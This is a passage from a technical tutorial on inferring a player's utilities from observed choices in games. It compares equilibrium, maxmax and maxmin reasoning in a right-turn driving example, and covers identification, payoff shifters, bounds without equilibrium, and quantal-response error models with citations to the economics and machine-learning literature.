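A maxmin driver waits at every threshold, so the recovered set is the whole range and the observer learns nothing. Under maxmax, the recovered set runs from −0.9 up to but not including 0.2, and from 0.5 to 1.

The gap between them is strange, because drivers with thresholds on either side of it wait. A driver with a threshold of 0.3 considers both outcomes of waiting safe enough, so he judges them by progress and scores both 0.1. Turning in front of a slowing car isn't safe enough for him, so he judges it by safety and scores it 0.2, which is higher, and he turns. A less cautious driver, with a threshold of 0, judges turning in front of the slowing car by its progress score of −0.5 and waits. A more cautious driver, with a threshold of 0.6, judges waiting for an accelerating car by its safety score of 0.5 and also waits.

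If the maxmax driver had turned, the recovered set would consist of the thresholds that waiting excludes, from −1 up to −0.9 and from 0.2 up to 0.5. The midpoint between −1 and 0.5 is −0.25, a threshold at which the driver would have waited. As with weights, an analyst who needs a single number can't safely take the middle of the range.

### How the work grows

The equilibrium algorithm needs at most one more test than the player has actions, regardless of the number of other players. Sarkar and colleagues describe its running time as linear in the number of actions. For maxmax and maxmin, the number of tests can be one more than the number of cells in the table, so with *N* players who have |*A*| actions each, the running time is of order |*A*|ᴺ.

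With four players and five actions each, equilibrium needs at most 6 tests, while maxmax and maxmin need up to 626. For a fixed number of players, the maximum for maxmax and maxmin is polynomial in the number of actions, but it grows exponentially with the number of players. If everyone has two actions, that maximum is 1,025 tests for ten players and more than a million for twenty, while equilibrium needs at most 3 in both cases.

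These figures count tests, and each test takes longer when there are more utilities to compare. A program that rereads all 625 cells for each of the 626 tests makes about 390,000 look-ups, which is still very little work for a computer. In games with many players, writing down the table is usually a bigger obstacle.

Several observations of the same driver are also easy to combine if the threshold stays the same. For ten games with 20 cells each, the analyst makes at most 200 cuts, which give at most 201 intervals, and tests one threshold from each interval against all ten choices. This gives the exact recovered set even for maxmax and maxmin, which Sarkar and colleagues handled only approximately when they inferred weights.

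The method also extends to a third objective. Suppose drivers consider comfort once an outcome is good enough on both safety and progress. They then have two thresholds, and the analyst divides the range of possible safety thresholds at the safety scores and the range of possible progress thresholds at the progress scores. This divides the possible pairs of thresholds into rectangles, at most 441 for a game with 20 cells, and the analyst needs only one test per rectangle.

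### When a safer and faster outcome looks worse

Equilibrium reasoning can produce gaps too. These are its recovered sets for all four outcomes of the right-turn game:

| Turning driver | Other car | Recovered set for *γ* |
|---|---|---|
| Waited | Sped up | −0.9 to 1 |
| Waited | Slowed down | −1 up to 0.2, and 0.8 to 1 |
| Turned | Sped up | −1 up to −0.9 |
| Turned | Slowed down | 0.2 up to 0.8 |

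The last row shows that the formula can assign a higher value to a choice that nobody who wanted to be safe enough and then make progress would make. Turning is worse here than waiting on both safety and progress, so no safety weight can explain it, but a threshold of 0.5 can. With that threshold, the driver considers waiting safe enough and values it at 0.1, its progress, but considers turning too dangerous and values it at 0.2, its safety. Under the formula, he therefore prefers turning because it is less safe.

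The formula compares one outcome's safety score with another's progress score, as if both used the same units. If the analyst multiplied every safety score by 0.4, the safety score for turning in front of a slowing car would fall from 0.2 to 0.08, below the progress score of 0.1 for waiting. The gap in the maxmax set would then disappear, although nothing about the road or the driver had changed.

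Sarkar and colleagues take the idea of a threshold from *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which Li and Czarnecki trained a program to drive in simulated traffic. But Li and Czarnecki started from a different rule, which they credit to Gábor and colleagues. It caps each safety value at the threshold, so that everything above the threshold is equally good. The program chooses the option with the higher capped value and uses the next objective only to break ties, so it never compares safety with progress.

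Applying this rule to the outcomes of the right-turn game removes the anomalies. If the other car slows down, waiting is at least as good on capped safety and better on progress, so an equilibrium driver waits at every threshold. A maxmax driver waits at every threshold above −0.9, with no gap, and a maxmin driver always waits. If the other car speeds up, an equilibrium driver also waits at every threshold above −0.9, almost exactly as before. Changing the units of safety would rescale the threshold but not change which choices the rule can explain.

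The interval algorithm still works with the capped rule, because the ranking of outcomes changes only when the threshold passes a safety score. The only difference is that each interval now includes its upper end instead of its lower one, because an outcome whose safety exactly equals the threshold now counts as good enough.

Li and Czarnecki replaced the fixed threshold with a tolerance, a limit on how much less safe an acceptable action can be than the safest one available. They did this partly because their program's estimates of safety were inaccurate. This version gives a simple inequality for an equilibrium driver who waits for an accelerating car. Waiting is safer by 1.4 points and turning makes more progress, so the driver's tolerance must be less than 1.4.

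## Why the recovered utilities differ and how to tell the models apart

These are the safety weights that each reasoning model recovers from the four possible outcomes of the right-turn game:

| Turning driver | Other car | Equilibrium | Maxmax | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waited | Sped up | 0.391 to 1 | 0.346 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Waited | Slowed down | 0 to 1 | 0.346 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Turned | Sped up | 0 to 0.391 | 0 to 0.346 | none |
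| Turned | Slowed down | none | 0 to 0.346 | none |

We can infer a driver's values from his choice only if we know which outcomes he compared, and each model assumes a different comparison. Suppose the driver waited while the other car sped up. An equilibrium driver compared waiting for an accelerating car with turning in front of it, so he gave up 0.9 points of progress for 1.4 points of safety. A maxmax driver near the cutoff compared waiting for a slowing car with turning in front of an accelerating one. He gave up the same progress for 1.7 points of safety, so a lower safety weight is enough to explain his choice.

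A maxmin driver who cares mostly about progress compared waiting for an accelerating car with turning in front of a slowing one. The turn scores lower on both safety and progress, so as he saw it, he gave up nothing by waiting. We therefore can't infer from his choice how much progress he would give up for safety.

### Where the models must agree

Every set for a driver who waited includes the weights from 0.391 to 1, and no set for a driver who turned includes a weight above 0.391. Above 0.391, waiting is strictly dominant, so all three kinds of player wait. The models can disagree only at weights where the better action depends on what the other car does.

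The models agree completely if the other player's action doesn't affect the payoffs, because each action then has a single value in the best, worst and actual cases. Xie (2022), in *Nonparametric Identification of Incomplete Information Discrete Games with Non-equilibrium Behaviors*, notes that a model of a single decision-maker can describe such a situation. The models also agree if the other player's action changes the payoffs of all the player's actions by the same amount. For example, a slowing car might make both waiting and turning safer, raising the payoff of each by 0.3.

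An observer who doesn't know how people reason can start with observations that the candidate models explain in the same way. Aradillas-Lopez (2025), in *Estimation and inference in discrete games with uncertain behavior*, does this for where two American home improvement chains, Lowe's and Home Depot, open stores. The chains might compete, which he models as equilibrium, or cooperate to maximise their joint profit. Under either model, both stay out of a market only if neither could make a profit there alone. The observer can therefore use which markets have neither chain to learn what makes a market profitable for a single one, without knowing whether the chains compete or cooperate. The effect of competition is harder to estimate because the models differ on it. Aradillas-Lopez found evidence of both kinds of behaviour, with cooperation less likely in larger markets.

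### Mistaking reasoning for values

If a maxmin driver with a safety weight of 0.2 waits while the other car speeds up, an analyst who assumes equilibrium will conclude that the driver's weight is at least 0.391. That would make a point of safety worth at least 0.64 points of progress to the driver, when it is worth only 0.25. The analyst overestimates the weight by attributing the driver's cautious reasoning to a greater concern about safety.

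The driver fears turning in front of a slowing car, which he values at −0.36 because of its poor progress score. He isn't worried about a collision, and turning in front of an accelerating car is his favourite outcome, at 0.62. As before, this depends on the odd score of −0.5. If it were 0.5, he would turn and the analyst wouldn't be misled.

Optimism can lead to the same mistake. A maxmax driver with a weight of 0.37 values the best case of waiting at 0.359 and the best case of turning at 0.297, so he waits, hoping the other car will slow down. If it speeds up instead, the equilibrium analyst again concludes that his weight is at least 0.391, because an equilibrium driver with a weight of 0.37 would have turned. Waiting for an accelerating car is worth only 0.248 to him. The error is much smaller than before, but the true weight is still outside the recovered set.

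An analyst can also make the opposite mistake. If an equilibrium driver with a weight of 0.37 turns in front of an accelerating car, an analyst who assumes maxmax concludes that the driver's weight is at most 0.346. An analyst who assumes maxmin finds no weight that fits, and so can at least tell that something is wrong.

Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, give an example with a single decision-maker. A ship's captain can sail to port A (worth 10), B (worth 5) or C (worth 1), but entering dangerous water subtracts 100. The captain is tired and prone to mistakes, so heads for B by a route that leaves room for error. An observer who assumes the captain plans perfectly will reject the true values, no matter how many voyages they see, because a perfect planner with those values would sail straight to A.

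### From wrong weights to wrong predictions

Suppose the other car is now further away, so turning in front of it as it speeds up has a safety score of −0.1 instead of −0.9. The other scores are unchanged. An analyst saw the driver wait in the original game, assumed equilibrium and settled on a weight of 0.5. If the other car speeds up again, this analyst calculates a utility of 0.45 for turning and 0.30 for waiting, so predicts that the driver will turn.

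The maxmin driver still waits. Turning in front of an accelerating car is now more attractive, but his worst case is turning in front of a slowing one, which is still worth −0.36. A maxmin driver would wait in the new game at any safety weight.

An analyst who kept the whole recovered set would have been less confident. Equilibrium drivers turn in the new game if their weight is below 0.6 and wait if it is above, so the range from 0.391 to 1 allows either choice. The other methods of choosing a single weight gave 1 and 0.65. Both correctly predict that the driver waits, but only by luck, since his weight is 0.2. Similarly, the analyst who used 0.5 correctly predicts that the maxmax driver with a weight of 0.37 turns in the new game, but for the wrong reason.

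Seeing the maxmin driver wait again might not reveal the mistake, because the equilibrium analyst could raise the minimum weight on safety from 0.391 to 0.6. If the safety score rose to 0.3 and the driver still waited, the minimum would rise to 0.818, and the analyst would infer that he cared even more about safety. Equilibrium would fail to explain his behaviour only if turning in front of an accelerating car became both safer and quicker than waiting, which is unlikely at a real junction.

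In some games, even unlimited data wouldn't reveal the mistake. Kashaev and Salcedo (2019), in *Discerning Solution Concepts*, consider two firms that each decide whether to enter a market. A firm that enters pays a net cost, which varies between markets and can be negative, and earns a fixed amount only if it enters alone. The firms know both costs, but the researcher doesn't. If both costs are positive but below that fixed amount, each firm wants to enter only if the other stays out.

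In equilibrium, one of them enters, and Kashaev and Salcedo assume that it is the more profitable one. Cautious firms instead rule out dominated actions and then use maxmin, so neither enters. (Ruling out actions first makes this rule strategic, unlike plain maxmin.)

Suppose the firms are cautious, each earns 1 when it enters alone, and the costs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Both firms then enter 25% of markets, only one enters 61%, and neither enters 14%. Equilibrium firms would produce the same percentages if each earned about 0.32 when it entered alone. A researcher who assumed equilibrium would therefore fit the data perfectly but underestimate the effect of competition by more than two-thirds.

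Suppose the government wants fewer markets without a firm, and offers the first firm a subsidy of 0.5 whenever it enters alone. The researcher predicts that the share of markets without a firm will fall from 14% to 8%, but it rises to 16%. With the subsidy, the first firm might enter some markets that it would previously have avoided. The second firm used to enter those markets safely, but now both firms stay out for fear of competition. With normally distributed costs, the subsidy backfires whenever a cautious firm earns more than about 0.67 alone.

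### Can behaviour reveal values at all?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The paper proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour. A driver who waits purely out of habit, for example, could value anything.

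Observing the person in more situations doesn't help, because the planner can specify what to do in all of them. The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person values nothing and follows a fixed habit.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and does it.
- The person hates doing exactly what they do, and always chooses what they hate most.

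Each of these is barely more complicated than a description of the behaviour itself, whereas a realistic account of someone's goals and biases is much longer. For any realistic account, there is also another, about equally complex, in which the person has the opposite goals and systematically acts against them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program, which depends on the programming language, so their argument applies only to "reasonable" languages, which they don't define exactly.

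Data can still sometimes distinguish maxmax, maxmin and equilibrium. Armstrong and Mindermann allow every conceivable planner, but an analyst who considers only these three reasoning models and rules out negative weights has already excluded the absurd explanations. A single turn in the right-turn game then eliminates maxmin. But the analyst can't justify the shortlist from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call such restrictions normative assumptions, and suggest that people share many of them because people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

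Even a sensible shortlist can include models that are impossible to distinguish using choices alone. In *Optimism and Pessimism with Expected Utility*, Dillenberger, Postlewaite and Rozen (2015) describe someone betting on whether it will rain more in northern or southern Ghana. He considers the two equally likely when he would win $100 either way. If the prize for the north rises to $1,000, he lowers its probability to 0.4, and at $10,000 he lowers it to 0.2, because he thinks luck is against him. His choices can be identical to those of someone whose probabilities never change, even though changing them with the prize seems irrational.

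For example, suppose a fair coin decides between two outcomes, and an ordinary expected-utility maximiser assigns them utilities of 1 and 3. She values the gamble at 2. A pessimist might assign the same outcomes utilities of 1 and 9 but think that the good one has a probability of only 3/8, so he values the gamble at 4. If the good outcome improves so that its utility to her is 5, she values the gamble at 3. The pessimist now assigns that outcome a utility of 25 but lowers its probability to 1/3, so he values the gamble at 9. His value is always the square of hers, so they rank all gambles with positive utilities in the same order.

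An analyst who used the ordinary model would predict the pessimist's choices perfectly but overestimate his aversion to risk. This matters to an adviser, such as a doctor recommending a treatment, who knows the true probabilities and wants to combine them with the person's own utilities. Dillenberger and colleagues show that infinitely many pessimistic and optimistic descriptions fit the same choices. Maxmin and maxmax are easier to detect because they can lead to different choices than equilibrium reasoning does.

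### Changing the payoffs

The most direct way to detect strategic reasoning is to test whether a player's behaviour changes when only the other player's payoffs change. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* defines this property as other responsiveness. Players who follow maxmax or maxmin never change their behaviour in this test.

A second change separates maxmax from maxmin. The experimenter pays the player a bonus whenever the *other* player takes a particular action. Such a bonus can change the best and worst cases but never a best response. Here is what a driver with a safety weight of 0.2 would do in three versions of the right-turn game:

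| Version | Equilibrium | Maxmax | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other driver always prefers to speed up | Turn | Turn | Wait |
| Other driver always prefers to slow down | Wait | Turn | Wait |
| As in the first version, but the turning driver gets a bonus of 1 if the other slows down | Turn | Wait | Turn |

Each model gives a different pattern of choices, so the three choices together show which model the driver uses, provided the driver uses one of these and knows about the changes.

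The test can't tell the models apart when the driver's weight is above 0.391, because waiting is then dominant and the driver waits in all three versions under all three models. *ElementaryNet* says only that changing the opponent's utilities can sometimes affect a strategic player's behaviour, so a lack of response in one game proves little. A driver with a weight of 0.2 would also wait in all three versions if they used minimax regret, or best responded to a fixed belief that the other car is equally likely to speed up or slow down.

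Someone who always aims for the highest total payoff also responds to other people's payoffs, so a response doesn't prove equilibrium reasoning. The experimenter can test for this aim with a game in which one action is best for the player whatever the other player does, but gives a lower total payoff.

### Variables that affect only one player

Researchers who study real markets or traffic usually can't change anyone's payoffs, but they can look for a variable that affects only one player's payoffs. Economists call this a payoff shifter, and they call the assumption that it doesn't directly affect anyone else's payoffs an exclusion restriction. For airlines deciding which routes to fly, one example is the distance between a market and an airline's existing network.

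Xie uses payoff shifters to infer payoffs and beliefs together. In a game with two firms, a firm's expected profit from entering a market is

profit if the rival stays out + effect of the rival's entry × believed probability of that entry

A change in the rival's costs doesn't affect the two profit terms, so if the firm enters more or less often after such a change, its beliefs must have changed.

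This gives a test of equilibrium, in which beliefs match the rival's actual behaviour. Suppose researchers estimate these entry rates from many similar markets:

| Firm's entry rate | Rival's entry rate when the firm's costs are low | Rival's entry rate when the firm's costs are high |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 70% |
| 40% | 85% | 60% |
| 60% | 75% | 40% |

Each row compares markets where the firm is equally likely to enter, and so expects the same profit. At each cost level, expected profit changes linearly with the believed probability that the rival will enter. The steps between beliefs must therefore have the same ratio in both columns. The rival's entry rate falls by 5 and then 10 percentage points in one column, and by 10 and then 20 in the other. The second step is twice the first in both, so the data are consistent with equilibrium. If the last entry rate were 50% instead of 40%,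 the steps in that column would be equal and, ignoring sampling error, researchers could reject equilibrium.

The test doesn't require a formula for profits or for the firms' private information. To recover the payoffs, however, Xie must also assume that the firms' beliefs are correct in at least a few situations, perhaps because the firms know those situations well.

For example, suppose we already know how to convert the firm's entry rate into its expected profit. (Xie's method also infers this.) In one familiar market, the rival enters 20% of the time and the firm expects a profit of 2. In another, the rival enters 60% of the time and the firm expects 1. If the firm's beliefs are correct in both, its profit must be 2.5 without the rival, and the rival's entry must reduce it by 2.5. If the firm's behaviour in an unfamiliar market implies an expected profit of 1.5, it must believe that the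 rival has a 40% chance of entering. If the rival actually enters 70% of the time, the firm's belief is wrong, but we have still recovered its payoffs.

This wouldn't work for a maxmin firm. In an entry game, such a firm acts as though its rival were certain to enter, so changes in the rival's costs don't affect what it does. Researchers could see that the firm wasn't playing an equilibrium, but they could infer only its profit with a rival in the market, not what it would earn alone.

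Kashaev and Salcedo also use payoff shifters to solve the problem in their entry example. They prove that researchers can determine whether equilibrium, maxmin or collusion produced the data if the shifters can take any value and affect behaviour only through payoffs. They also assume that the unobserved differences in payoffs follow a normal distribution or meet weaker technical conditions.

These requirements are hard to meet in traffic. How late the other driver is for work may shift that driver's payoffs, but it can't affect the turning driver's beliefs unless he knows about it.

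### Bounds without equilibrium

An analyst can also assume less about how players reason, rather than identify their reasoning model, and accept a wider range of utilities. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer (2008), in *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games*, replace the equilibrium assumption with rounds of reasoning. With one round, players best respond to some belief about the others, with no restriction on what that belief is. With two rounds, they also believe that the others are best responding to some belief, and so on.

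One round gives simple bounds in the right-turn game. Waiting is the best response to a slowing car at every weight, so a driver who waited could have any weight from 0 to 1. Turning is the best response to an accelerating car if the weight *s* is at most 0.391. At higher weights, turning is not a best response to any belief, so a driver who turned has a weight between 0 and 0.391. These bounds don't depend on what the other car did, and they contain all the recovered sets in the table at the start of this section.

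A second round can help if the analyst knows something about the other driver's utilities. If speeding up is dominant for the other driver, the turning driver expects it and best responds. The bounds are then the same as under equilibrium, 0.391 to 1 if the turning driver waits and 0 to 0.391 if they turn.

The analyst loses more information by giving up equilibrium in some games than in others. In entry games with two firms that know each other's payoffs, Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer show that two rounds allow the same outcomes as equilibrium, provided firms can randomise in equilibrium. If the firms have private information, the bounds approach the equilibrium result as the number of rounds increases when there is only one equilibrium, but stay wider when there are several.

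Molinari and Rosen (2007), in *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Games*, extend this analysis to games in which a higher action by one player makes the others want to choose higher actions too. Their main example is two firms that set prices for similar products. Suppose each firm sells 10 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price, and neither can charge more than 12. Both have the same unknown unit cost, and both charge 4. Under equilibrium, the cost must be exactly 1. Rounds of reasoning give these bounds instead:

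| Rounds of reasoning | Possible unit cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 3 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.81 to 1.10 |

An analyst who assumes three rounds therefore learns almost as much as one who assumes equilibrium. Molinari and Rosen warn that the bounds may be much wider in other kinds of games.

These bounds don't always include the true utilities of a maxmin player. Suppose a player has a safe action that yields 1 in both columns and two risky actions. One risky action yields 3 in the left column and 0 in the right, and the other yields 0 in the left and 3 in the right. Maxmin selects the safe action. But whatever the player believes about the columns, at least one risky action has an expected payoff of 1.5 or more, so the safe action is never a best response. An analyst who assumed even one round of reasoning would reject the correct payoffs. This can't happen when the player has only two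 actions. It also can't happen with maxmax, because a maxmax action is always a best response to the column where its payoff is highest.

### Combining the recovered sets

An analyst who trusts a shortlist of models but can't choose between them can report the union of their recovered sets. If the driver turned while the other car sped up, the union is 0 to 0.391, so the analyst can say with some confidence that the driver doesn't put much weight on safety. If the driver waited, the union is 0 to 1, because maxmin allows every weight. A union that includes such a model is uninformative, so it is better to report each model's set as well.

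With several observations, the range of possible weights depends on whether the driver could have switched models between games. Suppose he waits in the original game, then turns in the version where the safety score is −0.1, and the other car speeds up both times. If he reasoned the same way both times, the analyst should find the weights that each model allows across both games, then take the union. Equilibrium requires a weight from 0.391 to 0.6, maxmax requires one from 0.346 to 0.5, and maxmin can't explain the turn, so the union is 0.346 to 0.6. If he could have switched models, the analyst should take the union for each game first, then find where the two unions overlap. This gives 0 to 0.6, because he might have used maxmin in the first game and equilibrium in the second.

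Neither approach estimates how common each kind of reasoning is. Estimating that requires a statistical model of a mixed population, such as those in *Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* (2022).

### Inferring what players think of each other

Equilibrium analysis can also go wrong when players respond to each other but misunderstand what the others want. Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, give the example of two cars side by side on a two-lane road. One driver wants to move into the other's lane, and the other driver wants to stay there. Each is wrong about which lane the other wants, so both hold back and neither makes progress. An observer who assumes that they understand each other might conclude that both want to stay in their lanes.

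In the standard method, which Khan and colleagues call level-1 inference, the observer looks for one set of objectives that everyone in the game knows. In level-2 inference, the observer gives each driver a separate imagined game, containing the driver's real objective and the driver's guess about the other's objective. The observer finds an equilibrium of each imagined game and keeps only that driver's part of it, then looks for the objectives and guesses that best reproduce the movements of both cars.

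The extra flexibility makes the problem harder. Khan and colleagues prove that the problem isn't convex even in games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In their counterexample, two candidate solutions have errors of 0.061 and 0.603, but the solution halfway between them has an error of 0.404, more than the average of the two. A search that makes gradual improvements can therefore stop at a wrong explanation.

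This happened in the simulated lane change. At first, both methods wrongly estimated that the drivers were aiming for the middle of the road. Level-2 inference also wrongly suggested that each driver thought the *other* was aiming for the middle, which would have explained the deadlock. Once one of the cars began to change lanes, both methods gradually found the drivers' real objectives. The lasting advantage of level-2 inference here was that it could also detect the misunderstanding.

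Even so, it recovered only one of the two mistaken beliefs accurately. For the other, it correctly inferred that the driver expected the second car to prefer the bottom lane, but its numerical estimate never reached the true value. After the cars had separated, that driver's belief no longer affected his driving, so further observations couldn't improve the estimate.

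## Estimating utilities when players make errors

Suppose a camera records 1,000 encounters in which the other car slows down. The turning driver waits in 999 of them and turns in one. Under equilibrium reasoning, no safety weight is consistent with that turn, so no weight fits the whole record, even though every weight fits the other 999 encounters.

Statisticians compare parameter values by their likelihood, the probability that the model would produce the observed data. If the choices are independent, this is the product of their individual probabilities. An exact rule gives probability zero to any action it doesn't select, so a single such action in the data makes the likelihood zero. Here every weight has a likelihood of zero, so the analyst can't rank the weights by likelihood.

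Real people often take actions that have probability zero in equilibrium. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) pooled ten sets of laboratory data covering 142 games. In 82% of the games, at least one participant took an action that every Nash equilibrium gave probability zero. To keep the likelihood of the data above zero, they assumed that players sometimes choose uniformly at random, but this makes a serious mistake as likely as a trivial one.

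### Quantal response

Quantal response is a way of choosing in which better actions are more likely but not certain. In the usual version, called logit, a player who expects utility *U*(*a*) from each action *a* chooses it with probability

P(*a*) = exp[*λU*(*a*)] ÷ Σ_*a*′ exp[*λU*(*a*′)]

The precision *λ* measures how sensitive the player is to differences in utility. Take the driver with a safety weight of 0.2, and suppose he knows the other car is speeding up. Turning is worth 0.62 to him and waiting is worth 0.18:

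| *λ* | Probability of turning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 61% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 20 | 99.98% |

At *λ* = 0 he ignores his utilities, and as *λ* grows he approaches an exact best response.

With two actions, only the difference between their utilities matters. When the other car speeds up, the formula gives

ln[P(wait) ÷ P(turn)] = *λ*(2.3*s* − 0.9)

At *λ* = 5, a driver waits with probability 1% if *s* = 0, 50% if *s* = 0.391 and 99.9% if *s* = 1. Quantal response replaces the exact rule's sharp cutoff at 0.391 with a gradual rise. One wait is still weak evidence, and the most likely weight after seeing it is 1, the same extreme value that the linear program gave.

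Repeated choices are more useful. Suppose a driver waits in 70 of 100 encounters with an accelerating car. Under exact best response he must be indifferent, so his weight is 0.391, and it would be the same if he had waited 10 or 90 times. Under quantal response with *λ* = 5, the 70 waits imply a weight of about 0.465, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.50.

The logarithm also makes the problem linear again. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this linearity in two-player zero-sum games. If the analyst knows *λ* and the probability of each action, every ratio of two probabilities gives a linear equation in the weights. The paper proves that the weights are unique if and only if there are as many independent equations as weights. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) derives a similar formula for a single missing entry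 in a payoff table.

However, the analyst has to know *λ* to make this estimate. The same 70 waits would imply a weight of 0.576 with *λ* = 2 and 0.428 with *λ* = 10. Noti reports that *λ* = 1.05 fits one set of laboratory games best, but finding that value required knowing the payoffs.

### Responding to other people's errors

If everyone makes errors, a sensible player should allow for other people's errors. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, define a quantal response equilibrium as a combination of choice probabilities in which each player responds quantally to the others' actual choice probabilities. They prove that one always exists, and that in the logit version it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors disappear.

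For example, take the earlier case where the other driver gets 0 for slowing down, 1 for speeding up past a waiting car and −3 for speeding up towards a turning car. The turning driver again has a safety weight of 0.2. If both drivers have the same precision, the equilibria are:

| *λ* | Turning driver turns | Other driver speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 43% | 32% |
| 5 | 27% | 39% |
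| 50 | 25% | 56% |
| Nash equilibrium | 25% | 58% |

At low precision, the turning driver turns too often, so the other driver mostly slows down. One player's errors therefore change how both players behave, which adding random choices to the Nash equilibrium would not capture.

The quantal cognitive hierarchy model keeps the errors but drops the assumption that players predict each other correctly. As in level-*k* models, level-0 players are nonstrategic. Players at each higher level assume that everyone else is at a lower level, in the proportions in which those levels occur in the population, and respond quantally to that mixture. Researchers often assume that the levels follow a Poisson distribution, so the average level alone determines how common each level is.

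Suppose level-0 players choose at random, the average level is 1, and *λ* = 5. A level-1 turning driver expects the other car to speed up half the time, and waits 60% of the time. A level-1 driver in the other car expects the first driver to turn half the time, which makes speeding up so dangerous that he does it less than 1% of the time. A level-2 turning driver believes the other driver is equally likely to be at level 0 or level 1. He therefore expects the other car to speed up about 25% of the time, and waits 84% of the time.

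### How much depends on the error formula

Quantal response can also be described as a player adding a random error to the value of each action and choosing the action with the highest total. The logit formula follows from one particular distribution of these errors, which is a substantive assumption. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that if the analyst can choose the distribution freely, quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any single game, provided every action has some chance of occurring. This is true even if the errors must average zero and be independent across actions.

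Their construction is easy to apply to the right-turn game. When the other car slows down, waiting is better than turning by 0.6 at every safety weight. Suppose the driver makes no error about waiting, but his error about turning is +1 nine times out of ten and −9 the rest of the time, which averages zero. He then turns 90% of the time, whereas under logit he could never turn more than half the time, because turning is worse. A good fit therefore supports the model only to the extent that we have reason to believe the assumed errors.

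One solution is to vary the payoffs and assume that the player's errors follow the same distribution throughout. *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie, 2024) shows that with enough variation in money payoffs, researchers can estimate both the distribution of errors and how much people value money, without assuming a formula for either. In the paper's laboratory experiment, the data strongly rejected logit. Very small and very large errors were more common than logit predicts. Participants also tended to choose whichever action was at the top of the screen, a habit that an analyst who assumed logit could easily mistake for a preference.

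Tests that used standard assumptions, including logit errors, rejected quantal response for 70% of participants. Tests of the flexible version rejected it for 30%. So the general idea that people are less likely to make mistakes that lower their payoffs more was rejected for far fewer participants than the usual formula for it.

### Soft versions of maxmax and maxmin

Maxmax and maxmin players can make errors too. In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) developed linear4, a model that mixes uniform random choice with four simple rules: maxmax, maxmin, a fairness rule, and choosing the action that would be best if the other player did the same. Each rule puts all its probability on the action or actions it recommends.

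In *Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, Daniel Chui, Jason Hartline and James Wright replace the last rule with one that looks for the highest total payoff, and soften all four. They call the result quantal-linear4. Its soft maxmax rule chooses action *a* with probability

*f*_max(*a*) = exp[*λ*₀ max_*b* *u*(*a*, *b*)] ÷ Σ_*a*′ exp[*λ*₀ max_*b* *u*(*a*′, *b*)]

and its soft maxmin rule chooses it with probability

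*f*_min(*a*) = exp[*λ*₀ min_*b* *u*(*a*, *b*)] ÷ Σ_*a*′ exp[*λ*₀ min_*b* *u*(*a*′, *b*)]

The maxmax and maxmin rules are quantal responses that use an action's best or worst case in place of its expected utility. The fairness rule uses the smallest gap between the players' payoffs that an action could produce, favoring smaller gaps. The total-payoff rule uses the largest total payoff that an action could produce. All four rules share the precision *λ*₀. The model's overall prediction is a weighted average of the four rules and uniform random choice, with weights that sum to 1.

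The driver with a safety weight of 0.2 and *λ*₀ = 5 turns with probability 87% under soft maxmax and 6% under soft maxmin. If the mixture is 30% maxmax, 20% maxmin and 50% random choice, he turns 52% of the time.

### From jumps to kinks

Linear4 already avoids zero likelihoods, because random choice gives every action some probability, but it makes utilities hard to infer with gradient methods. Suppose a driver follows exact maxmax half the time and chooses at random otherwise. He waits with probability 25% if his safety weight is below 0.346, and 75% if it is above. On either side of that threshold, a small change in the weight doesn't change the likelihood, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show whether raising or lowering the weight would improve the fit.

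Chui and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested linear4 on synthetic data. Their search often returned a value with a lower likelihood than the true value. With soft maxmax and *λ*₀ = 5, the probability of waiting rises gradually instead, from 13% at *s* = 0.2 to 50% at 0.346 and 88% at 0.5, which gives the search a direction to follow.

They say the likelihood for quantal-linear4 is "continuous and differentiable" in the value they want to infer. It is continuous, but it isn't differentiable everywhere. The exponential smooths the choice between actions, but the maximum inside it still switches abruptly from one column to another.

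In the right-turn game, the column that gives the best case of turning changes at *s* = 0.577. The best case of waiting minus the best case of turning is 2.6*s* − 0.9 below that point and constant at 0.6 above it. With *λ*₀ = 5, the probability of waiting therefore rises to 95% as *s* approaches 0.577 and stays there above it. Its slope is about 0.59 just before that point and 0 just after, so it has no derivative there.

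The likelihood can also be highest at the kink. Suppose the driver turns, which exact maxmin can't explain at any weight. Soft maxmin gives the turn a probability of 5% at *s* = 0, 11% at *s* = 0.577 and 0.1% at *s* = 1. The likelihood comes to a sharp point at 0.577, where the worst case of turning switches columns. A search that stops only when the slope is zero would never stop there.

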